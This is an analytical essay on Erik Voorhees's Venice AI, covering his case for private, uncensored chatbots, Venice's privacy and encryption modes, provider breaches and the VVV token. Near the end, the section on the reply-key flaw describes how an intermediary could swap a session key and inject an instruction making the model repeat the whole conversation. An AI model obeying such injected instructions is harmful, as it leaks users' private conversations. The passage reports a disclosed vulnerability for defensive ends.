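# Erik Voorhees and Venice AI: the case for private, uncensored and unlogged AI

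## Voorhees's argument for separating AI from the state

Venice AI is a chatbot and developer service that Erik Voorhees, a Bitcoin entrepreneur, launched on 10 May 2024. It does much of what ChatGPT does. At launch, it offered conversation and image generation, kept chat histories in the user's own browser and took payment over a blockchain, according to The Block's *ShapeShift founder Erik Voorhees launches generative AI platform Venice* (2024). Voorhees promised that the company would not store what people asked or restrict what the models answered. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), Venice offers more than 200 models, and its co-founder is Jesse Proudman, who had earlier sold a cloud company to IBM.

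Voorhees came to AI from cryptocurrency. In 2012 he started Satoshi Dice, a gambling game that, according to Cryptonewz's *Erik Voorhees* (2024), once accounted for half of all Bitcoin transactions. In 2014 he launched ShapeShift, an exchange for swapping one cryptocurrency for another. ShapeShift announced in 2021 that it would hand control to a DAO, an organization whose token holders vote on its decisions. It also agreed to pay a fine to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and to comply with a cease-and-desist order. Cryptonewz's *Erik Voorhees, ShapeShift Founder, Unveils Privacy-Focused AI Platform 'Venice'* presents the fight with the SEC as what turned him toward AI.

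His argument depends on a few facts about how chatbots work. A user sends a prompt, which may be text, an image or a file, and a computer runs a trained model to produce the answer, a step called inference. Large models need expensive hardware, so the prompt usually travels to a machine that somebody else operates. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models secret, so customers have to go through them or their partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model or alter it, including by training it to refuse fewer requests. Venice began with open models. Axios (2024) reported at launch that it ran on one from Nous, and that the machines doing the inference were not given the identity of the person who had sent a request.

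Chatbot companies have practical reasons to keep logs. Users like to return to old conversations, and logs help companies improve their models. According to *Your data never left your computer* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve its models and that every other developer of language models does too. OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT content unless the user opts out, but not on business accounts or developer traffic unless the customer opts in (Popular AI, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026). Logs also help with safety, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

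### From church and money to mind

Voorhees gave his reasons in an essay called "The Separation of Mind and State", which he published with the launch. The comparison behind it was older than Venice. While he was still running ShapeShift he told a Bitcoin conference in Texas that the freedom to choose one's money resembled the freedom to choose one's religion, as Bitcoin Magazine's *Erik Voorhees* records. In the essay he carried the thought over to AI and asked, in a line that HeyBeluga quotes, "what of monopoly control over mind?" He went through the reasoning again in April 2025, in an interview that Chris (2025) published as *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*. Laid out as steps, it runs roughly like this:

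1. Central powers have always tried to capture the systems at the foundation of society.
2. People have resisted by pulling those systems out of their reach. The separation of church and state protected religious liberty and also made government more objective. The cypherpunks of the 1990s used encryption to do the same for private communication, and Bitcoin's pioneers set out to do it for money.
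3. So no particular group of people should monopolize a foundational institution.
4. Machine intelligence is becoming such an institution.
5. So no particular group should monopolize machine intelligence, and people should be able to use it without anyone's permission.

Money is the weakest of the three precedents in step 2. Many countries have written the separation of church and state into law, and encryption now protects most web traffic, but states still issue the currencies in which nearly everyone earns and pays taxes. Bitcoin has provided an alternative for those who want one, which is less than separation but perhaps a fairer guide to what Venice could hope for.

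The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Voorhees supports with a prediction about AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. He told Chris that organizations now have a large advantage over individuals in processing information, and that agents could remove that advantage. But if central authorities control the agents, he predicts, those authorities will entrench themselves further.

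The five steps include nothing about logs or refusals. To get from "no monopoly" to "private and uncensored", Voorhees needs another premise, roughly that a company that reads every prompt and decides which ones to answer already has the kind of control over thought that step 5 rules out. He comes closest to stating this in a passage of the essay quoted by Axios, where he complains of "paternalistic censorship" and asks whether users are talking to an AI or to "a multi-billion dollar bias simulator".

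### An AI company compared with a church and a state

That complaint is about a company, but the essay's title names the state. The difference matters because a state can tax and imprison people, and they have to emigrate to leave it. OpenAI has neither power, and a customer who dislikes its answers can switch to a competitor the same afternoon or run a small open-weight model at home. No AI developer holds a monopoly in the strict sense, and Venice's existence is some evidence of that.

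An AI developer looks more like a church than a state, because it is one of several bodies that each have a doctrine. Disestablishment stopped governments from favoring one church over the rest, but it never obliged a church to preach what it did not believe. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid a government to dictate what models may say, and it would protect Anthropic's right to train a model that refuses some requests as much as Venice's right to offer one that does not. This supports having many kinds of AI, but it gives no reason to think that any particular one should be uncensored.

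Voorhees's answer is that he never meant the principle to apply only to governments. He speaks of "any specific group of people". Archetype's *Self-Sovereign Intelligence*, in which the investment firm explains why it backed Venice, describes his premise as covering companies and organizations generally. Venice's chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor, took the same position at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. According to the summary of her talk, *The Future of AI* (Baker-Taylor, 2024), no entity, "private or public", should have the power to monopolize truth.

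This makes the position consistent but weakens the comparison with an established church, which was objectionable largely because people could not get away from it. Without coercion, the argument has to rest on how concentrated AI is and how long it will stay that way, which are empirical questions. Archetype's own examples fit this argument a little awkwardly. IBM dominated computing until the personal computer came along, Microsoft lost its dominance when software moved to the web, and smartphones weakened the telephone carriers' control. An investor can reasonably take this history as a reason to fund a challenger, but it is also a reason to expect that competition will weaken today's leaders without any doctrine of separation.

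A better argument for bringing in the state is that a government can read what people tell an AI company without owning the company, by serving legal papers on whoever keeps the logs. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, in the second half of 2025 the company received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, affecting 84 accounts. It received 224 requests for other account information and complied at least in part with 146, affecting 307 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one case. These numbers are tiny for a service of ChatGPT's size and nothing like mass surveillance, but OpenAI did disclose data in response to about four in five requests for content. On this reading, the word "state" in Voorhees's title fits only the half of his case that concerns privacy.

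### Two complaints with two remedies

Voorhees treats spying and the control of answers as separate problems in his product pitches, for example on the launch site hunted.space. The two problems also need separate arguments.

The argument against surveillance starts from what people tell chatbots about, such as medical questions, business plans and marital trouble. Once a company stores this material, thieves can steal it, courts can demand it and future management can profit from it. Voorhees and Baker-Taylor appeared on the crypto podcast Unchained four days after the launch. According to the summary in Unchained's *Erik Voorhees' New Venture* (2024), they described such stores as honeypots, a security term for something that attracts attackers. The proposed remedy is to store none of this material. Someone could accept this whole argument and still want the model to refuse many requests.

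Voorhees opposes censoring what the model may say. When Chris asked how Venice balances free speech with ethical use, Voorhees rejected the question. He argued that speech between a person and a machine cannot be unethical "because there is no victim". In his view, harm begins when somebody acts on the result, and this no more justifies limiting the machine than limiting a pencil. When Chris raised unchecked misinformation, Voorhees asked who would do the checking and said that truth comes out of free competition between ideas.

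The comparison with the pencil leaves out that these models are useful because they can supply knowledge their users lack. The main dispute over uncensored models is whether this produces victims in practice. The appeal to competition has a simpler weakness, because ideas can compete even when some competitors filter what they say. Venice also makes editorial choices of its own. Voorhees told Chris that his staff stress-test models for censorship and leave some off the platform.

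So either complaint can apply without the other. A company could log everything and refuse nothing. OpenAI does something close to the reverse for some business customers. It offers them zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts or answers once it has served a request, but the models still refuse some requests.

Detecting misuse can require a record of earlier requests, because a question about a company's network may be innocent on its own but not as one of forty in a week. Anthropic therefore requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI has been testing another approach, called Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.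 The data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds.

Anyone who thinks some prompts lead to real victims has to decide whether privacy is worth the loss of detection. Voorhees doesn't weigh the two because he denies that there are victims at the stage of the prompt. On this point his case for privacy depends on his case against censorship, so a reader who accepts only the case for privacy still has to weigh it against lost detection.

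### The cypherpunk inheritance

Voorhees counts the cypherpunks among his forerunners. They were programmers and activists who wanted to secure privacy through cryptography instead of relying on law or trust. In their best-known text, "A Cypherpunk's Manifesto" (9 March 1993), Eric Hughes began by claiming that an open society in the electronic age needs privacy. He added that privacy becomes widespread only as part of a social contract, and called on cypherpunks to make the networks safer for privacy.

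David Hoffman's *What the Cypherpunks Saw Coming* (2026) applies the manifesto to Venice. The essay appeared on 23 May 2026 in Bankless, a crypto newsletter whose team discloses that it holds crypto assets. Hoffman borrows an old cypherpunk analogy, in which a sealed envelope looks suspicious when everyone else sends postcards but ordinary when everyone uses envelopes. In his version, prompts to the large labs are postcards and Venice provides the envelopes.

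The case for urgency rests on how AI labs make money. Hoffman argues that they still work for their users because they are currently funded by subscriptions and venture capital. Once they go public, they will owe their shareholders a return, and they hold more intimate data than any social network ever did. Hoffman points to the uproar when OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ads would not influence answers, but many people did not believe it.

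Hoffman concedes that Venice "isn't a true protocol", because it has centralized operators and needs a team to maintain it. By "protocol" Hoffman means a system like Bitcoin, which runs on public rules and has no company at its center. The concession weakens the essay's argument more than Hoffman acknowledges. If the problem with the labs is that their investors will one day want a return on user data, Venice could face the same pressure. Its own investors put in $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion some weeks after the essay appeared, SiliconANGLE reported. A design in which the company cannot read prompts would protect Venice users, whatever its owners come to want. Hoffman seems to see this, and ends by demanding privacy that users can verify.

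The envelope image also raises a difficulty because, by Hoffman's own reasoning, choosing Venice is itself a signal as long as most people keep sending postcards. The manifesto supports only one of Venice's two promises, since the passages Hoffman quotes are about privacy and don't address whether a company should filter its software's output.

### What has happened to people's chats

In the pitch on hunted.space, Voorhees claims that mainstream chatbots keep every prompt "forever", tie it to the person who wrote it and let governments, hackers and other outsiders have it. Taken literally, this is false, as the retention terms above show. The weaker claim that users of mainstream chatbots cannot count on their prompts staying private or being deleted has held up much better.

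The clearest test came from a copyright lawsuit in which the New York Times sued OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. The newspaper also demanded 20 million private conversations, a demand that OpenAI described as an invasion of its users' privacy in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

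OpenAI did not want to keep this data and fought the order in court. The episode therefore supports Voorhees's argument better than an example of corporate greed would, because it shows that a court can override even a sincere promise to delete data. A court could also issue a similar order to Venice, which could be forced to comply wherever its own servers handle prompts in readable form.

A class action in California goes further, alleging that OpenAI shared user data deliberately. According to the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026), the plaintiffs say that OpenAI built Meta's and Google's tracking tools into ChatGPT, and that users' sensitive queries reached both companies without consent. These allegations carry little weight until a court has examined them.

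The dispute of September 2026 is harder to weigh. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the equations of fluid motion. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the most famous in mathematics and closely related to theirs. An internal model had found the solution in about 88 hours. OpenAI had begun the effort after hearing rumors that it later traced to the two mathematicians.

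Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster writes that he asked again about training and got no answer. Some of the press turned this into an accusation of theft. Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, wrote that the mathematicians had accused OpenAI of combing through their logs. But Smithsonian Magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying that he did not know whether their data was used and "I am not accusing anyone of anything".

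OpenAI replied in its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It also noted that the proofs differ significantly, and that the two teams had proved different results on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the same about the Euler work at a press briefing, but Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution to the full problem followed a method similar to the pair's. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* points out that no independent process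 has tested the competing accounts of what the two sides said to each other in private.

A second mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, has raised a similar doubt about another OpenAI result, the construction of the first non-sofic group. Whether such groups exist had long been an open question in algebra. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, Thom says OpenAI gave him a misleading answer when he asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions had been included in the training data. He has not shown that they were included.

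There is no evidence in this case that anyone at OpenAI read a customer's work and copied it. But OpenAI's own statement shows that neither the customer nor the company can say for certain where the drafts ended up. De-identification removes the name from a prompt but leaves the idea. That protects a patient asking about a rash, but it does little for a mathematician with an unpublished proof, because the idea is the valuable part. Willison complains that outsiders still cannot tell what a lab means when it says it uses data to improve its models.

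The large labs have started to respond. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. In this system, a prompt travels encrypted to protected hardware, and only the code running there can read it. If private inference becomes a standard product, customers will be able to get much of the privacy Voorhees asks for from the companies he opposes, but those companies' models will still refuse some requests.

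## How a prompt travels through Venice and who can read it

Voorhees promised that Venice would not store what people asked, but their questions also pass through machines that other companies operate. Suppose a man who takes HIV medication asks whether he can safely add an antidepressant. His browser sends the question to Venice's proxy, a server that forwards requests without revealing the sender to the recipient. The proxy sends the question to a machine with GPUs, the processors that run large models, and the answer comes back the same way.

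### From the browser to the GPU and back

The question travels to the proxy over HTTPS, the encryption that ordinary websites use. The man's internet provider can see that he has connected to Venice but cannot read what he wrote. But HTTPS protects a message only between two machines, so the proxy decrypts it on arrival. According to Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models*, a guide for developers, requests reach the company's servers as plain text in every mode except end-to-end encryption (E2EE).

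At that moment Venice can read the question and knows which account sent it. The man's only protection is the company's promise, in *Privacy*, that it does not store or log prompts and answers "for normal inference", a phrase it does not define.

The proxy then opens another HTTPS connection, to whoever operates the GPU. Venice describes these operators as a collection of decentralized providers. They can read the question, because the model needs the plain text, but Venice does not tell them who asked it. This keeps the man anonymous as long as his prompt doesn't identify him. If he pastes in a letter from his clinic, the operator gets his name and diagnosis along with the question.

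The answer can be read at the same two points on its way back. Venice is not supposed to keep it, and in most modes neither is the GPU operator, so the man's browser should hold the only lasting copy.

### What the browser keeps and what Venice keeps

Venice keeps the conversation history in the user's browser, so a user who clears the browser's site data loses it, and Venice has no copy to restore. Conversations on a laptop don't appear on the user's phone, because syncing them would mean sending a copy somewhere else. Local storage also doesn't protect the history from someone who can open the laptop.

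Because the server stores no messages, it must receive the earlier ones again with each follow-up question. If the man goes on to ask about alcohol, the GPU operator receives the whole exchange, including the HIV medication. It does not receive his other conversations, as NEAR AI (2026), which runs private inference for Venice, explained when the two companies announced their partnership.

Venice also holds data about the request, listed as account or wallet identifiers, IP addresses, browser or device information, timestamps, the model chosen, token counts (how much text went in and out), billing amounts and product event logs. It uses this data for purposes including billing, analytics and preventing abuse, and its documentation doesn't give a retention period. A court could demand these records, which would not reveal the man's diagnosis but could show that his account sent several long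 requests from his home IP address at three in the morning.

### Four privacy modes

A user chooses a privacy mode by choosing a model. In anonymous mode, Venice forwards prompts to other companies' models and withholds the user's identity, but those companies can read the prompts and may keep them. In private mode, Venice uses providers that have agreed by contract to zero data retention (ZDR).

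Venice added two stronger privacy modes in March 2026 with NEAR AI and a similar company, Phala. Both modes use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read. In TEE mode, the prompt still passes through Venice's proxy as readable text. In end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) mode, the user's device encrypts the prompt so that only code inside the TEE can decrypt it.

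| Mode | Who can read the prompt, by design | What the user relies on | Claim about logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice and the model's provider | Venice's promise, the provider's own terms | Venice does not log; the provider may |
| Private | Venice and the GPU operator | Venice's promise, a ZDR contract | Neither one logs |
| TEE | Venice and the code in the TEE | Venice's promise, the hardware, the code | Venice does not log; the GPU operator cannot |
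| E2EE | The code in the TEE | Encryption, the hardware, the code | Neither Venice nor the GPU operator can log |

A company that promises not to log prompts can break that promise, and a court can override it, as one did with OpenAI. If the system never gives the company readable text, the company cannot log it and has nothing to hand over. That is a much better promise, but users may have only the company's word that the system works this way.

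To prove that it does not log prompts, a provider needs evidence that outsiders can check. TEEs provide some through attestation, a certificate signed by the hardware that identifies the code it is running. If that code is public, anyone can inspect it for code that saves prompts. Venice's two TEE modes can support a no-logging claim about the protected machine, provided the attestation covers all the code that handles readable text. No mode lets Venice prove that its own proxy keeps no logs, and only E2EE is meant to make such proof unnecessary.

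In announcing the partnership, NEAR AI wrote that neither it nor Venice would see users' data. By Venice's own account, this is wrong for plain TEE mode.

### How the encryption works

E2EE requires software on the user's side, which Venice refers to as the client. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The client creates a pair of keys for the session, one private and one public. It sends Venice a nonce, a random number it will use only once, and asks for the TEE's attestation. The reply contains the nonce, the TEE's public key and signed evidence about the code.
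2. The client checks the evidence. The nonce has to match, so that nobody can pass off an old certificate as a new one, and the TEE must not be in debug mode.
3. The client and the TEE agree on a secret key. The TEE has a private number *b* and has published *bG*, a multiple of a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve. For each message the client picks a new private number *a* and computes *aG*. The client can then calculate *a(bG)* and the TEE can calculate *b(aG)*, which are the same point. Somebody who sees only *aG* and *bG* has no practical way to find it.
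4. The client derives an encryption key from that point, encrypts the question and sends it through Venice together with *aG*. The session's public key, which the TEE will need for its reply, travels alongside in a plain header.
5. The TEE works out the same encryption key, decrypts the question and runs the model.
6. The TEE encrypts the answer to the session's public key, and the client decrypts it with the private one.

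The prompt's privacy depends on the check in step 2. The example code in Venice's guide compares the nonce and then reads a field in which Venice's server reports that verification succeeded. A developer who relies on this code alone is still trusting Venice, because a dishonest server could fill in the same field and supply its own public key. For finished products, Venice advises developers to check Intel's signature themselves.

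Encryption also disables features that need readable text outside the TEE, which Venice lists as web search, memory, summaries and some tool use. The man with the HIV medication can hide his question from Venice, but the model then cannot search the web for recent warnings about the two drugs. Both TEE modes currently work only with text models, although NEAR AI had announced image models.

The term "end-to-end encryption" slightly overstates what the system provides. It comes from messaging apps such as Signal. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) describes content in those apps as private to the participants in a conversation. On Venice, only one participant is a person, and the other is a computer in somebody's data center.

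Juraj Bednar (2026), a Slovak cypherpunk who wrote an open-source client for Venice's E2EE, traced the prompt to that far end in August. A machine run by Phala decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the GPU machine. The user cannot check the GPU machine directly, but can verify the code on Phala's machine, which is supposed to require an attestation from the GPU machine first. Bednar thought this was a good design with some bad settings. When the GPU machine failed the check, Phala's machine recorded the failure and sent the prompt anyway. Phala could also have installed a login key that gave someone full control of the protected machine, and the attestation would not have revealed it. Nor did the attestation cover the software that ran the model on the GPU, so the cryptography did not stop that software from logging prompts.

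According to Bednar, E2EE on Venice did not yet prove that nobody logged. He was satisfied that Venice as a company "genuinely cannot read your prompts", but that turned out to be too generous.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

A ZDR promise is hard for customers to test because they cannot search a provider's disks. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, described an indirect test. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and fake credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the team knew which prompt that person or program had read.

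At least three providers had suffered breaches, the earliest from mid-July, and none of them knew until the researchers told them. In the largest case, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief took every test request sent during a few short windows in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the thief was evidently copying traffic as it arrived. ZDR doesn't address such copying, because it governs what a provider does after serving a request. Moore wrote that a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," and some of the prompts stolen from the other two providers carried a ZDR flag.

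Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace for cheap inference had turned on logging and were collecting customers' prompts. One router forwarded some of its traffic to that marketplace without telling anyone. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name had systems that opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The lab's software also accessed prompts that the team had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

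OpenRouter, which distributes requests among many providers, reacted within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which customers reach particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax then admitted that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and opened some of them. MiniMax said it had found no sign that the prompts themselves had reached third parties.

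It is unclear whether Dragos sent any of its prompts through Venice, so the study is not evidence of whether Venice leaked. It is relevant to the private mode because that mode depends on the same kind of contract with the same kind of company. A stolen key proves that somebody read the prompt, but a provider that quietly stores everything and never uses the keys would also pass the test.

### Breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

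OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed. Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and OpenRouter links to an incident report from Phala. Phala's apparent involvement is awkward for Venice because Phala runs only TEE-based inference and its machines decrypt Venice's E2EE prompts.

Miller writes that the attacker came in through Phala's monitoring dashboard and that the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, so the hardware was not at fault. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that production traffic was passing through Phala software left in such a mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of its traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November.

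NEAR AI's breach was different because the TEE was on and working. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. An attacker used the flaw to run code on one inference server, and could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them on 8 November. The attacker also downloaded account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that were running outside the TEE. NEAR AI says it has fixed the flaw on all its servers.

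Attestation could not have prevented this, because it shows a user which code is running, and the genuine code was vulnerable. Publishing the code did help outsiders come close to finding the flaw. In August, teemoon, a small company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had noted that the SGLang control routes required no password, but it missed the two further steps that made an attack possible. According to Miller, the TEE software behind NEAR AI and Phala has had one professional audit, in 2025, and volunteers have done the rest of the reviewing.

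Neither incident shows that anybody read a Venice user's prompt. NEAR AI does not say whose requests were on its affected server, and it is not known whether Venice's traffic passed through the affected server at Phala.

### The flaw in the reply key

On 25 November a security researcher known as KTibow publicized a weakness in Venice's own design. It concerns the session's public key, which travels in a plain header in step 4.

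Encryption to a public key works like a padlock that anyone can close but only the holder of the private key can open. The man's client sends its public key along with his encrypted question, and the TEE uses that key to encrypt the answer. But the public key is sent outside the encrypted message, so Venice's server can replace it with its own. If it does, the TEE can't detect the swap and encrypts the answer with Venice's key. Venice can then decrypt the answer, read it, re-encrypt it with the man's key and send it on. His client decrypts it as usual.

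An answer about combining HIV drugs with antidepressants reveals most of the question. As KTibow pointed out, the intermediary can easily get the rest by also adding an instruction to repeat all the previous content. Anyone can encrypt such an instruction with the TEE's public key. The model would then repeat the conversation, and the TEE would encrypt that output to the intermediary's key.

This account follows Miller, who notes that Venice's server already rewrites the header on every request. A dishonest employee, or a hacker who had taken over the server, would only need to change what the server writes. A court order might also force that change. The format came from NEAR AI, and Phala had kept it for older clients. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed the problem, including two by Bednar and one by Miller.

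Miller describes what an intermediary could do and does not accuse Venice of having done it. But E2EE was meant to make it impossible. With the flaw in place, users have to trust Venice not to tamper with the header, much as they have to trust its promise in private mode. Reading the text would still require deliberate interference, whereas in the other modes the server receives it routinely.

The obvious fix is to put the reply key inside the encrypted part of each message and have the TEE check it there, so that the server could not replace it unnoticed. As of early December 2026, Venice showed no sign of having answered KTibow publicly or fixed the flaw, and it still tells developers to send the key in a plain header.

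### Private inference at the large labs

OpenAI is testing private inference, and Anthropic has published a white paper on running it in protected virtual machines. Customers who use such a service directly would have no reseller like Venice in between that could swap a key. They would still face the problems that NEAR AI and Phala had, because a lab can misconfigure a TEE or run faulty software inside it as easily as a small company can.

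Bednar points out that an operator who substitutes a different model gives the user worse answers but does not leak what the user typed. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep their model weights secret and still offer evidence that they do not log prompts. They would have to let outsiders inspect the software around the model, because a certificate identifies that software without showing what it does with a prompt.

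## The VVV token and how access is paid for

Encrypting a prompt does not hide who paid for it. AI companies usually sell developers access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and charge by use to a payment card that carries a legal name. Paying by card is also a problem for AI agents, which cannot open bank accounts or pass identity checks but can hold the keys to a crypto wallet.

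Venice said its VVV token was meant "primarily for agents, to reduce economic friction", as quoted in Olatunji's *Aerodrome Finance Suspends Contributors Over Insider Trading During Venice's VVV Token Launch*. An agent or its developer would stake (lock up) VVV and receive a daily supply of inference for as long as the tokens stayed locked. The agent would use a wallet instead of an account, with no identity check and no bill for each request.

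### How staking divided the capacity

At first, stakers divided Venice's API capacity among themselves in proportion to their stakes. The formula was:

*a* = *C* × *s* / *S*

Here *a* is a user's daily allowance, *C* is the capacity Venice offers per day, *s* is the number of tokens the user has staked and *S* is the total staked by all users. According to *Venice*, an account of the scheme by the investment firm Spartan Group, only active stakers counted toward *S*. Users drew on their allowance, which reset each day, without spending their tokens.

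Suppose Venice offers capacity worth $20,000 a day and users have staked 10 million tokens. Someone who staked 1,000 of them has a ten-thousandth of the total and gets $2 of inference a day. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how other changes would affect that person.

| Situation | Total staked | Daily capacity | Allowance for 1,000 VVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | $20,000 | $2 |
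| Others stake 10 million more | 20 million | $20,000 | $1 |
| Venice then doubles its capacity | 20 million | $40,000 | $2 |

According to *What is VVV?*, a third-party guide, the real capacity was at one point $18,148 of credit a day, close to the figure in the first row.

Developers could not plan around this, because an app that needed $2 of inference a day would run short in the second row even though neither the app nor its stake had changed. Venice also paid stakers in newly issued VVV, which they could stake too, so anyone who left their stake unchanged held a slowly shrinking share of the total as others added to theirs.

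### DIEM and the current rules

In July 2025, in Venice's *Change Log* (2025), the company told users that it would turn its unit of credit, the Diem, into a token that VVV holders could create for themselves. It said this would allow a market in computing capacity, which users had long requested. DIEM launched the following month. Venice now describes the process like this:

1. A holder stakes VVV and receives the same amount of sVVV, or staked VVV.
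2. The holder locks some sVVV and mints DIEM with it. The amount of sVVV required for each DIEM rises as more DIEM comes into existence.
3. The holder stakes the DIEM. Each one gives $1 of Venice credit per day for as long as it stays staked, and any credit left at midnight UTC expires.
4. To leave, the holder unstakes the DIEM, which takes a day, and burns it, which means destroying it permanently. This unlocks the sVVV, and converting that back to VVV takes another seven days.

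Locked VVV still earns new tokens at 80% of the normal rate. The other 20% goes to Venice as payment for computing, according to Venice Guide's unofficial *VVV Staking Guide*.

Under this scheme, other people's stakes no longer shrink anyone's allowance, but as Venice grows, latecomers have to lock up more VVV for the same dollar a day. In spring 2026 it took about 685 staked VVV to mint one DIEM, according to Own Your Mind's *DIEM*. People can also buy DIEM from each other. The Defiant's *Erik Voorhees' Venice AI Leads Altcoin Market* reported a price of $586 per DIEM in February 2026. At that price, a buyer would have to use the whole dollar every day for about 19 months to get $586 of inference, but would still own the token and could sell it.

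Each staked DIEM provides $1 of credit a day, to be spent at prices Venice sets. Other stakers cannot dilute that credit, but a price rise would reduce what it buys, and the promise of perpetual credit can last only as long as Venice does. Own Your Mind reports that 38,182 DIEM existed and 77% of it was staked, equivalent to about $29,400 of credit a day.

Under the current rules, staking VVV earns new tokens, while staking DIEM provides the daily allowance. Developers can also prepay in dollars or use x402, which lets a wallet pay for each request in USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. x402 brings back the charge per request that VVV was supposed to remove, but it requires neither VVV nor a long-lived API key.

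The promise of access without an account now holds better for software than for people. A person needs a Venice account connected to a wallet to use the staking dashboard, but an autonomous agent can get an API key directly from a wallet that holds staked VVV.

### Who got the tokens

VVV launched on 27 January 2025 on Base, a network that runs on top of Ethereum and has the backing of the crypto exchange Coinbase. Venice's fact sheet gives a starting supply of 100 million tokens, half of which the company would give away, but the amounts in its list add up to 110 million. The list counts the team's 10 million twice, once on its own line and once inside the 35 million for the company. The breakdown in DefiLlama's *Venice (VVV) Token Unlocks* adds up correctly:

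| Recipient | VVV |
|---|---|
| Venice users | 25 million |
| AI and crypto communities on Base | 25 million |
| Venice, the company | 25 million |
| Venice's team | 10 million |
| Incentive fund | 10 million |
| Supply for trading pools | 5 million |

On launch day, CoinMarketCap's *Venice AI token that gives private access to DeepSeek hits $1.6B* put Venice's share of the tokens at 35% and listed none for the team. The 35% equals the company's and the team's shares combined.

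Venice's figures for new issuance also conflict. The fact sheet says 14 million tokens a year, while a later help page, *What are the tokenomics of the Venice token (VVV)?*, says issuance started at 10 million. The higher figure is more likely to be right, since reporters gave it on launch day. Venice has since cut the rate several times, reaching 6 million a year in February 2026. Venice Guide gives a schedule that would have brought it to 3 million by July.

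According to Venice's *Who qualifies for the VVV user airdrop?*, users qualified for the giveaway if they had earned at least 25 points in the app and been active after 1 October 2024, but they had to upgrade to a paid Pro subscription to claim their tokens. The community half was for projects such as Virtuals, a platform for creating AI agents, and Aerodrome, an exchange on Base.

Claims closed after 45 days. By then more than 40,000 people had claimed 17.4 million tokens, as Tikta reported in Unchained's newsletter, and Venice burned the rest, about two-thirds of the giveaway, on 12 March 2025. The burn increased everyone else's share of the supply, and the share allocated to the company and its team rose from 35% to about half.

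### The launch and the insider-trading allegations

VVV's price reached $16 on the first day. Jaupi, in *Erik Voorhees' Venice AI Launches VVV Token*, reported a fully diluted valuation of $1.6 billion, which is the price multiplied by all 100 million tokens, including those nobody could trade yet. The tokens in circulation were worth about $306 million, according to CoinMarketCap. Coinbase listed VVV within hours, which it rarely does for a new token.

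The next evening the price fell by as much as half. *Venice AI's VVV Drops 50% as Insider Trading Concerns Swirl* (Malwa, 2025) connected the fall to reports that insiders had made millions, and linked to an X post by the account chadderbiz. Two contributors to Aerodrome, where VVV had its trading pool, had bought tokens after trading opened but before any public announcement. Their position grew from $50,000 to $1 million in less than an hour.

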